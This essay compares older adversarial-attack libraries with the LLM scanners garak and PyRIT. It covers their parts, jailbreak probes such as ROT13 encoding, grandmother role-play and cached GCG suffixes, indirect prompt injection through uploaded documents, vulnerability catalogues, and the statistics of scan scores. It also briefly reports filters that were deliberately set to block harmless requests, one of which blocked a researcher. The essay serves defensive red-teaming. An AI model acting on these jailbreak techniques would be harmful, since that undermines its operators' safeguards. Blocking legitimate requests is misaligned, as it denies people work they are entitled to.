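Rauber and colleagues had earlier divided Foolbox into a model, a criterion (the test for success), a distance and an attack. The attack is the largest part because it proposes changes and selects which to try. Foolbox's FGSM, for example, searches for the smallest step that fools the model, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

Derczynski and colleagues gave garak four main parts. A generator connects garak to the target, a probe supplies the prompts, a detector examines the replies, and a buff alters prompts before garak sends them. In PyRIT, datasets hold the prompts, converters rewrite them, and scorers evaluate the replies. Memory stores the exchange, and an orchestrator, as Microsoft still called it in January 2025, runs the attack.

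| Function | Foolbox | TextAttack | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to the system under test | Model | The user's model | Generator | Target |
| Supplies the starting material | Image and label | Text and label | Probe | Dataset |
| Proposes changes | Attack | Transformation | Buff | Converter |
| Measures or limits the changes | Distance | Constraints | – | – |
| Chooses what to try next | Attack | Search method | Probe, if adaptive | Orchestrator |
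| Judges the result | Criterion | Goal function | Detector | Scorer |
| Keeps track of a conversation | – | – | Attempt, in current versions | Memory |

### A film review in TextAttack

The review "Perfect performance by the actor" shows how TextAttack's parts work together in the TextFooler attack. Morris and colleagues give only the first and last scores, so the others here are invented.

1. The classifier rates the original review positive, with 99% confidence.
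2. The search method deletes one word at a time to see how far the positive score falls. Without "Perfect" it is 60%, without "performance" 94% and without "actor" 97%, so the search begins with "Perfect".
3. The transformation proposes up to 50 words with similar embeddings, among them "flawless", "perfectly" and "spotless".
4. The constraints reject "perfectly" because it is a different part of speech. They also reject words and sentences too far from the original in meaning, and do not allow changes to common words such as "by" and "the".
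5. The goal function scores the sentences that remain. With "flawless" the review is still 98% positive, but with "spotless" it becomes negative, with 100% confidence, and the attack stops.
6. If no word had changed the label, the search would have kept the one that lowered the positive score most and moved on to "performance".

The classifier's outputs determine what TextAttack tries next, so nobody can predict how many queries an attack will take. To avoid repeat queries, TextAttack stores the classifier's output for every text it has tried. This alone made the genetic algorithm five times as fast.

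### A song lyric in garak

One of garak's probes contains text in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and asks the model to decode it. Derczynski and colleagues include an example from a test of GPT-3.5 in which the text was a harmless song lyric. A run goes as follows:

1. The harness, which organises the run, loads the probe. According to the documentation for garak, it then reads the probe's own settings to get the list of detectors to use.

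2. The probe turns each of its prompts into what garak's *attempt* page describes as an object that tracks one prompt and its results.
3. If the user has switched on any buffs, they alter the prompts. This probe needs none, because its prompts already contain the encoded text.
4. The generator sends each prompt to the target several times. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives the default as five, but this run used ten.
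5. The detector searches every reply for the decoded lyric.
6. An evaluator converts the detector's scores into passes and failures, and garak copies the failures into a "hit log".

GPT-3.5 decoded the lyric, so garak logged a hit. The whole run, which included many other probes, produced 11,426 of them.

TextAttack's goal function tests for success during the search and steers it, whereas garak's detector tests for success only after the probe has finished, so no reply can affect a later prompt. A probe with 30 prompts and five replies to each therefore takes 150 queries however the target behaves. garak's *Writing a Probe* recommends a minimum of about 30 prompts, since a percentage based on one or two would mean little.

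TextAttack avoids sending a model the same input twice, on the assumption that the output would be the same, while garak repeats each prompt because a chatbot may refuse four times and comply the fifth.

garak's parts are less interchangeable than the table suggests. Another entry in the hit log comes from a probe that asks whether 7253 is a prime number. It is, so the detector counts any reply that begins with "No" as a failure. If a tester paired this detector with a probe that requests malware, it would report a refusal beginning with "No" as a successful attack. garak therefore has each probe name its own detectors. Foolbox had a similar restriction, because some of its attacks worked only with particular criteria.

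### Changes without constraints

The scanners still have transformations, but call them buffs or converters. TextAttack can misspell a word or replace its letters with similar-looking characters. garak's buffs can paraphrase a prompt, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. Microsoft lists converters that turn a prompt into a Word document or write it on an image, and a user can apply several in a row.

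TextAttack uses its constraints and search method to select among the proposed changes. garak has no such filter after a buff, so it sends all the altered prompts to the target. It can also apply a buff to the replies, for example to translate them back before running the detector, a step that was never needed for a classifier's label.

Neither scanner has a standard part that corresponds to distance or constraints. Most attacks on chatbots have no original input to stay close to, but constraints also checked that the altered text kept its meaning. If a paraphrasing buff turns a request for help with a burglary into a question about home security, the target gives a harmless answer and garak records a pass, although the target never received the harmful request. A tester would have to read the altered prompts to notice.

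### Replaying stored inputs

A garak probe with fixed prompts has a precedent in Foolbox. Most of Foolbox's attacks search for a perturbation, but PrecomputedImagesAttack uses altered images that the user supplies along with the originals. Given an original, it looks up the altered version and tests whether that version fools the model. Rauber and colleagues included it so that researchers could test images made with other software.

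A researcher could do the same with the film review by saving the "spotless" version and sending it to other classifiers without running TextFooler again. This takes one query per classifier, but tests only whether an example made for one model fools another.

garak does exactly this with some jailbreaks. Its GCGCached probe sends suffixes from earlier runs of GCG, and it has cached versions of TAP and AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Other probes store prompts that people wrote, including one with 666 jailbreaks collected from online communities.

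Each of Foolbox's stored images belongs to a particular original, so a researcher can still measure the distance between them, whereas a stored jailbreak may have no original. Supplying stored inputs was also just one unusual attack in Foolbox, but it became the usual form of a garak probe, for which a programmer ideally has to supply only a list of prompts.

### Search returns in adaptive probes

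Derczynski and colleagues recognised that a fixed plan can make a test brittle and covers only a small part of what a user might type. They therefore included an attack generator, atkgen, which writes each prompt in response to the target's last reply.

To build the attacking model, the researchers took conversations between human testers and a chatbot, published by Anthropic, and used a classifier to pick out those in which the chatbot had said something toxic. They then trained GPT-2 on the testers' side of these conversations. The finished model held five-exchange conversations with seven targets. The share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta. For GPT-4 it was 2.9%.

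These figures depend heavily on the toxicity classifier, whose quality the team did not know. The same classifier selected the training conversations and evaluated the results, so atkgen may have learned partly to provoke replies that the classifier wrongly labels toxic. Also, atkgen is not a search in TextAttack's sense, because it receives only the latest reply and does not compare several prompts and keep the best.

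garak's current version has more general code for adaptive attacks. In an IterativeProbe, the target's reply helps determine the next prompt, and the probe can run the detector during the conversation and stop when it finds a success. The success test is then back inside the loop, as in TextAttack.

Combining this with repeated replies can make the number of prompts grow exponentially. If a prompt gets five different replies, the probe writes a follow-up to each, and those five follow-ups may get 25 replies. By the tenth turn, the default limit, one opening prompt could have led to almost two million prompts. garak avoids this by stopping after a set number of attempts. TextAttack's beam search limits similar growth more selectively, by keeping only the highest-scoring candidates at each step.

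From its first release, PyRIT could adapt its attacks. As Microsoft described it, the tool sends a prompt, scores the reply and uses the score to produce the next prompt, until it achieves the tester's goal. The scorer therefore both detects success and guides the search, as TextAttack's goal function does.

### Memory for conversations

Multi-turn attacks also require a record of the conversation. The older libraries stored only the progress of a search. Foolbox, for instance, kept the smallest successful perturbation found so far, so a researcher could pause a long attack and resume it later.

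A chatbot's reply can depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so each time PyRIT sends a new message, its memory supplies the previous ones. garak's attempt object now stores whole conversations too, with a separate history for each reply to a prompt. GOAT, one of garak's newer probes, keeps two histories of the same conversation. The attacker model's history includes its reasoning about what to try next, while the target's contains only the prompts and replies.

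PyRIT's memory is also useful when an attack has more than one target. In an indirect prompt injection, the first target might be an online storage account, where PyRIT uploads a document with hidden instructions, and the second is the assistant that will read the document. PyRIT has to store the document's address between the two steps. Foolbox and TextAttack didn't need this because their attacks gave the altered input directly to the model.

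### Separating the technique from the goal

Both scanners have since changed some of their parts. PyRIT's orchestrators are now called attacks, which is also Foolbox's name for the part that does much the same thing. Microsoft has added scenarios, which run standard sets of tests, and registries, which help users find the available parts. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 also renamed strategies "techniques" and shortened "PromptConverter" to "Converter".

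A more important change, made in PyRIT 0.10.0, separates what an attacker wants from how they ask for it. Microsoft's *Releases* explains that PyRIT had used one kind of object for both. In its example, the goal is to get an offensive joke, and the prompt is a story about a late grandmother who used to tell such jokes.

garak is making a similar change. Its older probes usually tie one technique to one kind of failure. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* introduces "intents", which are behaviours that a tester wants to provoke, such as giving out product keys or producing hate speech. A single technique, such as the grandmother role-play, can then be tried with many intents. Ten techniques and 20 intents would give 200 combinations, without anyone having to write 200 probes.

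This is close to TextAttack's separation of the transformation from the goal function. It is harder to achieve for a chatbot, because each new intent needs a detector that recognises the behaviour in free text. garak does not yet have detectors for all intents, and in July 2026 its developers described the feature as experimental and incomplete.

Separating the technique from the behaviour also lets a tester check whether the technique made a difference. garak's developers want to test each behaviour without an attack first, since a tester doesn't need a role-play if the model gives out product keys when asked directly. The direct request serves as a kind of original input.

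An example run in Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* shows why the comparison with a baseline matters. PyRIT tested whether GPT-4o would repeat an offensive or malicious text sent to it in Base64. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, but so did the only baseline attempt. The run therefore gives no evidence that the encoding helped, although one attempt is too few to measure the baseline success rate.

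### Inheritance or the same solution twice

Some of the similarities the table shows between the two generations would appear even if their developers had never seen each other's work, because any automatic test needs something to test, something to send and a way to judge the result. Shared names, data or unusual design choices are better evidence of borrowing.

There is plenty of evidence of borrowing among the scanners. PyRIT's encoding scenario copies the design of garak's encoding probe and uses the same data by default. Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0.0 added other techniques ported from garak, including web injection. Augustus keeps garak's names for its parts, including the unusual word "buff".

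The papers for two of the older libraries, Foolbox and TextAttack, both acknowledge CleverHans as a predecessor. But the TextAttack paper's discussion of related work does not mention Foolbox, so even the similarity between Foolbox and TextAttack may be partly a coincidence.

The evidence for borrowing between the generations is much weaker. Derczynski and colleagues mention ART as a library for image systems, but they cite neither Foolbox nor TextAttack. They compare garak's probes and detectors to Nmap, its collection of attacks to Metasploit, and its buffs to fuzzing, a way of testing software with large numbers of modified inputs. garak's *Buffs* page uses some of the older vocabulary ("augment, constrain, or otherwise perturb") for what buffs do to the exchange with the target, but a buff doesn't have to meet the older requirement that the change be small.

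PyRIT's developers knew about the older designs, since Microsoft had built Counterfit on ART and TextAttack. But PyRIT grew out of the red team's own scripts, and its announcement lists PAIR and garak as related work, not the older libraries.

I think the scanners' developers most likely borrowed from one another and from security software, and arrived at TextAttack's divisions largely on their own. They were late to separate technique from goal. TextAttack had a version of that separation in 2020, and a team that started from its design would probably have included it from the beginning. The missing citations don't prove that the developers had never seen TextAttack, because programmers often borrow ideas without recording it.

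## What it means to scan a model for vulnerabilities

Derczynski and colleagues call garak an "LLM vulnerability scanner" on its website. The name comes from network security, as do Nmap and Metasploit, the two tools they compare garak to.

Each service on a computer listens on a numbered port, usually 443 for a secure website. Nmap, which dates from 1997, sends packets to the ports, and the replies often reveal which program is behind each port and its version. If Nmap shows that a server runs an old program, a tester can use one of Metasploit's ready-made attacks to check whether an intruder could break in.

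garak sends prompts instead of packets. The comparison with Metasploit concerns new attacks. Derczynski and colleagues note that a contributor can add one to garak by writing a single probe, much as contributors add attacks to Metasploit.

A tester can tell that a web server may be vulnerable before attacking it, by checking whether its version number is old. A tester learns much less from a chatbot's name, because companies update models in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so the only way to find out whether a jailbreak works is to try it.

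### Four conditions for a useful scan

Scanning works well for ordinary software because the weaknesses are already in a catalogue, a tool can recognise them from outside, a test gives the same answer each time, and a patch removes them. The catalogue is usually the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which MITRE maintains and which gives each known software flaw a number.

| Condition | Outdated web server | Classifier with adversarial examples | LLM that answers a jailbreak |
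|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued | Yes, with the affected versions | Only as a type of attack | Partly: databases list some jailbreaks |
| Recognisable from outside | Usually, from the version number | Yes, by attacking it | The reply is visible, but someone must decide whether it is a failure |
| Same answer each time | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| A patch removes it | Yes | No, but retraining can make attacks harder | A fix for one wording may miss another |

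Suppose a CVE record lists a flaw in every version of a web server before 2.5, and the server reports version 2.4. The scanner can flag the flaw without attacking the server, and the administrator can remove it by installing 2.5. The scanner may be wrong, because some vendors fix flaws without changing the version number, but the administrator can check for this.

The HopSkipJump attack can find an altered photograph that a husky detector mislabels, without access to the detector's internals. The detector will normally mislabel that photograph every time. But recording this in a vulnerability catalogue would add little, because almost any classifier has adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduces their number but doesn't eliminate them.

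A chatbot may refuse a jailbreak that it answered a minute earlier, so testers need repeated trials. Repairs are also harder to confirm. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that publishes security warnings, described two jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven, with almost the same wording on each service. CERT/CC reports that vendors altered their services in response, but lists no repaired version that a customer could check for. DeepSeek replied that the first was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability".

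In 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the model disregard them, so no patch can rule out every jailbreak (Help Net Security, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, 2026). The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems about the limits of systems with a finite number of rules, and NIST describes it as a limit on "conventional security models". It shows that such a prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it easily. A patch that forces attackers to make 10,000 attempts instead of ten is therefore still useful, but a clean scan cannot show that no jailbreak remains.

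### Recognising a failure by its signature

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise a virus by its signature, a sequence of bytes found almost nowhere else. The makers of these programs agreed to treat a harmless file called EICAR as if it were a virus, so that people can test the programs safely. One garak probe tries to make the target output EICAR's signature, which a detector can find by searching for the exact text.

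garak's searches for phrases such as "Developer Mode" work in the same way but less reliably, because a chatbot can comply with a jailbreak without using any of the listed phrases. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a signature detects only a single known issue. They therefore use trained classifiers as well, but warn that each new model may produce new forms of output. To measure a detector's accuracy, someone may have to label replies from every model separately.

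### The same reply under two policies

Even a perfect detector could not settle whether a reply reveals a vulnerability. Derczynski and colleagues call the notion of a vulnerability "nebulous" and write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". In their view, getting harmful text out of a model without a policy may be bad form but is not a security issue.

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that secretly records everything typed on a computer, and the model writes one that works. In a children's tutor, this is a serious failure. In a malware laboratory, an analyst may need exactly this program to test detection software, and a refusal would be the problem. garak would record the same hit in both places. By contrast, both a school and a laboratory would want to fix the web server flaw because it lets strangers in, though perhaps with different urgency.

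If the user has no policy, garak's probes and detectors in effect supply one. Treating working malware as a failure is a sensible default for most applications, though not for the laboratory. Derczynski and colleagues also recommend using a scan to help write the policy. This is slightly circular, since the policy determines which hits matter, but an organisation can scan first, decide which hits it objects to, and test again under the new rules.

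### Bug bars, databases and top-ten lists

Several organisations have tried to supply the missing catalogue. Microsoft began with a bug bar, a guide that staff use to decide how serious a reported flaw is. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote one for machine learning as a supplement to the company's ordinary bug bar. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) then added categories for AI products and services. Here are some entries from Microsoft's current version:

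| Finding | Rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection or an adversarial example lets an attacker steal another user's data or act on their behalf, with no action by the user | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click something | Important |
| An attacker copies a confidential model through its replies | Critical |
| An attacker learns whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
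| An attacker extracts the system prompt, the application's hidden instructions | Not a vulnerability |
| The model produces harmful content | No rating; Microsoft decides only whether to investigate |

Microsoft puts adversarial examples and prompt injection in the same category and rates both by what the attacker gains. The rating does not depend on the size of the change to the input, which the attack libraries measured. Microsoft does not rate a jailbreak that only produces harmful text, although it does consider how detailed the reply is and whether the information is already available.

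The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects evidence from many organisations. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report of one occurrence from a vulnerability, which is a failure that recurs. Majumdar, who also worked on the garak paper, announced 277 new reports in *What's New in AVID* but no new vulnerability records, because the field had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the vulnerability scanner garak's results for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 as a separate report for each probe. It classes these results as "measurements", not vulnerabilities, and reserves "detection" for a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

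OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in LLM applications. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. Builders can use the list to learn what kinds of problem to look for, but it doesn't identify flaws in specific products, so a scanner cannot use it as it would use CVE records.

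### CVE numbers for model behaviour

Some prompt injection flaws get CVE numbers. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the general weakness, and 29 CVE records cite it. One from November 2026 covers the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix. It lists versions 2.0 to 2.52.0 as affected and 2.53.0 as fixed, as a record for a web server would. The flaw is in the program's code for reading documents, not in the model's weights.

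NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should stay with frameworks and apps. It proposes two tests for assigning one to a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a CVE number to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either test, because a model that answers a jailbreak is applying its weights as trained. It makes a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, since users can identify the tampered file.

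The argument about intended function is weak, because a program with a bug also runs exactly as written, and a developer who trained a chatbot to refuse did not intend it to comply. The argument about helping users is stronger, because customers would not have learned what to install from a separate number for each service that CERT/CC listed.

NVIDIA also compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The fault lies with the application that passes the commands on, not with the database. But a programmer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, whereas an LLM often cannot tell which instructions are malicious, according to the Common Weakness Enumeration entry. The developers responsible for an LLM application therefore do not always have a complete fix.

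NVIDIA supports garak, but NVIDIA's own argument implies that most of what garak finds in a model alone would not qualify for a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) similarly excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and asks people to report them separately. It also generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a working group's draft guidance on AI products, which emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than models.

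The definition of a vulnerability is still inconsistent. Another CVE record from November 2026 covers an assistant that reveals its system prompt, though Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 115 vendors were silent on how they handled AI vulnerabilities, 46 had clarified their approach and 103 had restrictive policies.

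In 2026 Anthropic also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It rates jailbreaks by how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

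Resilient Cyber objects that such a scale should also account for where the model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous if the model can control a company's live systems than if it only answers customers' questions.

### How regrouping changes the headline

garak can group its results by the OWASP list, by AVID's taxonomy or by a third scheme called Language Model Risk Cards. Derczynski and colleagues attach taxonomy tags to each probe, so regrouping needs no new tests. This invented example has four probes, each with 100 replies:

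| What the probe sends | Failures | Group by method | Group by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encoded request for a slur | 60 | Prompt injection | Offensive text |
| A plain request for a slur | 0 | Ordinary request | Offensive text |
| A document with a hidden instruction to leak data | 40 | Prompt injection | Data leak |
| A coding question that may produce invented packages | 44 | Ordinary request | Unsafe code |

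When replies are grouped by method, the failure rate is 50% for prompt injection and 22% for ordinary requests, so prompt injection looks like the main problem. When the same replies are grouped by harm, the rate is 44% for unsafe code, 40% for data leaks and 30% for offensive text. Unsafe code now has the highest rate, and the most successful probe is in the offensive text group, which has the lowest.

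Derczynski and colleagues warn about this effect and advise users to choose a taxonomy that suits the application. Different readers may also need different groupings. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* offers auditors a view that groups failures by their effects and developers one that groups them by stage of development.

### Who can repair the model

A researcher who used CleverHans or ART to find a weakness in a model could use the same library for adversarial training, because they had the model's weights and training data. A company that pays to use someone else's chatbot usually has neither, so after a scan it often has to ask the developer to correct the model itself.

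The company can still change the system around the model. NVIDIA recommends controlling access, monitoring queries and filtering outputs. Suppose a hidden instruction can make an email assistant forward the user's inbox. If the company adds a confirmation step, the model may still follow the instruction, but no email is sent until the user approves it. This step alone lowers the flaw from critical to important under Microsoft's bug bar. Removing the assistant's permission to forward email would block this attack completely.

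A scan of the model alone would give the same result before and after these changes. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not cover problems such as poor access controls in the wider system, and suggest combining it with other security tools.

Filters can also stop known attacks. After Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber. That figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block some harmless requests, and Resilient Cyber's author triggered one while looking for research papers on jailbreaks.

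Known failures are worth testing for because attackers can find them too. Derczynski and colleagues accept that garak may at first help malicious users, but argue that publishing attacks on ordinary software has encouraged research into defences. A company can also rerun the failed prompts after every change to its system. But if it has blocked only those exact prompts, the rerun will show no failures even though a reworded version still works. It should keep some probes aside when making repairs, or use garak's attack generator, which testers can retrain on earlier successful attacks to produce new prompts.

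## What a scan score measures

To tell whether a scan score has improved after a repair, a company needs to know what the score counts and whether anything else changed between the two scans.

### Three scores for one attack

Researchers who attack classifiers mainly report one of three scores. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a stated amount. The second score, which Foolbox used, is the average size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an input, with no limit on that size. The third is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which LLM scanners also usually report.

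Suppose a classifier labels four of five images correctly, and the smallest changes that fool it on those four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08:

| Score | Limit of 0.03 | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 2 of 5, or 40% | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Attack success rate | 2 of 4, or 50% | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Average smallest change | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

A 50% success rate therefore means little without the limit. A jailbreak has no size to limit, but the number of attempts has a similar effect, because an attacker with more attempts will reach more of their goals.

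To compare two classifiers, testers need the same images, attack settings and measure of distance. They also need the same limit, unless they report the average smallest change. With a classifier on their own computer they can arrange all of this, but a hosted LLM leaves more open:

| Condition | Classifier on the tester's computer | Hosted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A file that stays the same | The provider may update the model under the same name |
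| System prompt | None | The application's builder may change it |
| Sampling settings | Usually none, since the same input gets the same label | Temperature and other settings may differ, and some services do not let users choose them |
| Success test | A comparison of labels | A detector, which may itself be a hosted model that changes |

If a provider offers dated model versions, a tester can avoid silent updates by using one. The tester can also keep the prompts and run the detector locally. But an outsider testing a finished application usually cannot find out whether its system prompt has changed.

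### One attempt or a hundred

Take a prompt that succeeds 2% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100.

Success per attempt and success per goal can therefore be far apart. An attacker reaches a goal, such as getting instructions for breaking into a house, if any attempt works. The gap also depends on whether the successes fall evenly across the goals. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 goals with one prompt per goal:

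| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% for every prompt | 20% for 10 prompts, zero for the other 90 |
| Average success per attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Goals reached within 10 attempts | 18% | 9% |
| Goals reached within 100 attempts | 87% | 10% |

Two models can have the same score per attempt, even if an attacker who keeps retrying could get one to comply with almost every harmful request and the other with very few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own unknown chance of success when estimating the risk from repeated attempts.

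garak now prints both kinds of score. According to garak's *Reporting* page, the pooled rate covers all replies together and understates the risk, because a jailbreak that works on one reply in five is a working jailbreak. A second score, hit@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k replies to a prompt is a failure, then averages this over the prompts. If one of five replies was a failure, there are ten ways to choose two of the five, and four of them include the failure, so hit@2 is 40%. By the same method, hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%.

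The more useful score depends on the attacker. Someone trying a jailbreak at home can keep asking, so success per goal is closer to the real risk, but someone who hides an instruction in a single email may get only one chance. For attackers who need reliability, *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. A prompt that works 90% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

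Published comparisons have mixed these scores. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the sampling settings without changing the request. It collected 392 replies to each request and used a second model to pick the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

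A repeat of the experiment used 49 replies at each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The settings mattered mainly when combined with many attempts.

Repeating a request was also a strong attack. When each of 160 unaltered requests was sent to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but to count as effective, a new jailbreak should beat plain repetition.

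The precision of a score also depends on the number of different prompts. If 50 of 100 prompts succeed, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a drop to 45 after a repair may be due to chance. Sending each prompt five times reduces the randomness in the replies, but the scan still tests only 100 different prompts.

### When the detector makes mistakes

A detector can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Suppose a scan collects 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones:

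| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The scan reports a success rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%, and two out of three flagged replies are harmless. If the developer then halves the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only to 12%, so a reader would underestimate the improvement.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true success rate, the expected score is

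(share of harmful replies caught × α) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − α))

A tester who knows both shares can calculate the true rate from the score. Here it is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. But the shares may differ from one model to the next. In one example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one system scores 60% and the other 46%. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed harmful replies on the second.

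Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely for each goal. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. With 100 attempts per goal, a model that never failed could still appear to fail on most goals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request with random spelling changes. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges together did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

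These results probably make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary scan. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the labelled replies were harmful. It reports a count of 1,437, which is 22% of the total, but gives the percentage as 78%.

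A similar test shows how much the choice of detector can affect the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unaltered requests had a success rate of 100% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, 50% when judged by a language model, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Changing the evaluation procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

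Judges can also miss harmful replies, which makes a model look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to a reply, such as to its style, could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it misses, by up to 24 percentage points. A developer could therefore lower a model's score by changing its writing style, without making the model safer.

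garak adds a margin of error to a success rate when there are at least 30 results. If it has measurements of the detector's accuracy, the margin includes the detector's mistakes. Otherwise garak assumes a perfect detector, and garak's developers have not measured them all. A narrow margin may then mean only that the scan was large.

### Why a fixed set of prompts ages

A tester could avoid some of these problems by using the same prompts and detector for every new release, but the prompts would become less useful as developers trained their models to refuse them. Derczynski and colleagues describe the conversations behind atkgen, garak's attack generator, as "somewhat stale", because developers had already used them to teach models what not to say.

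Suppose 30 of 100 stored jailbreaks work on a model in January. The developer trains the model on those prompts, and by June only two work. If someone rewrote the 100 prompts, though, 25 of the new versions might work. The June score of 2% would then mostly measure how well the model had learned the stored prompts.

Adding new prompts causes the opposite problem. Contributors to garak keep adding more aggressive probes, so an unchanged model's scores will gradually get worse, according to garak's introduction. A model's score can therefore improve as prompts age or worsen as new ones are added, even when its resistance to a new attacker has stayed the same.

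### Discovery and the wish to compare

Derczynski and colleagues see these problems as a reason not to use garak as a benchmark, and call it "pointless" to treat the results as one. A benchmark suits people who already know which weaknesses they are looking for, whereas garak is meant to help users find weaknesses they had not considered. Users can also choose different probes for each run. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, and adds that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared.

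A company choosing between two models still has to compare them. The safety research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and a buyer could reasonably act on it, even though the zeros apply only to the attacks FAR.AI tried.

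garak's developers have also made comparison easier, despite their own warnings. garak's *Calibration* page explains how the tool compares a model with a group of recent ones. It subtracts the group's average pass rate from the model's and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's scores vary. If the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model with a pass rate of 52% gets +1.2, which garak describes as "much better than average". Yet nearly half of the attacks on it succeeded. Updating the group keeps the comparison current but makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

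garak can also reduce a whole scan to one number from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains, it grades each probe and detector pair on both its pass rate and its comparison with other models, and keeps the lower grade. It then takes a harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply, within each of two tiers of importance. The top tier counts twice as much as the other. Suppose the grades are 5, 5 and 1 in the top tier and 4 and 4 in the second:

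Top tier: 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.14

Second tier: 4

Overall: (2 × 2.14 + 4) / 3 = 2.8

An ordinary average of the five grades would be 3.8, partly hiding the failure. Even so, garak's documentation says that relying on the tool's overall score instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions", and that users should compare scores only from the same version and configuration.

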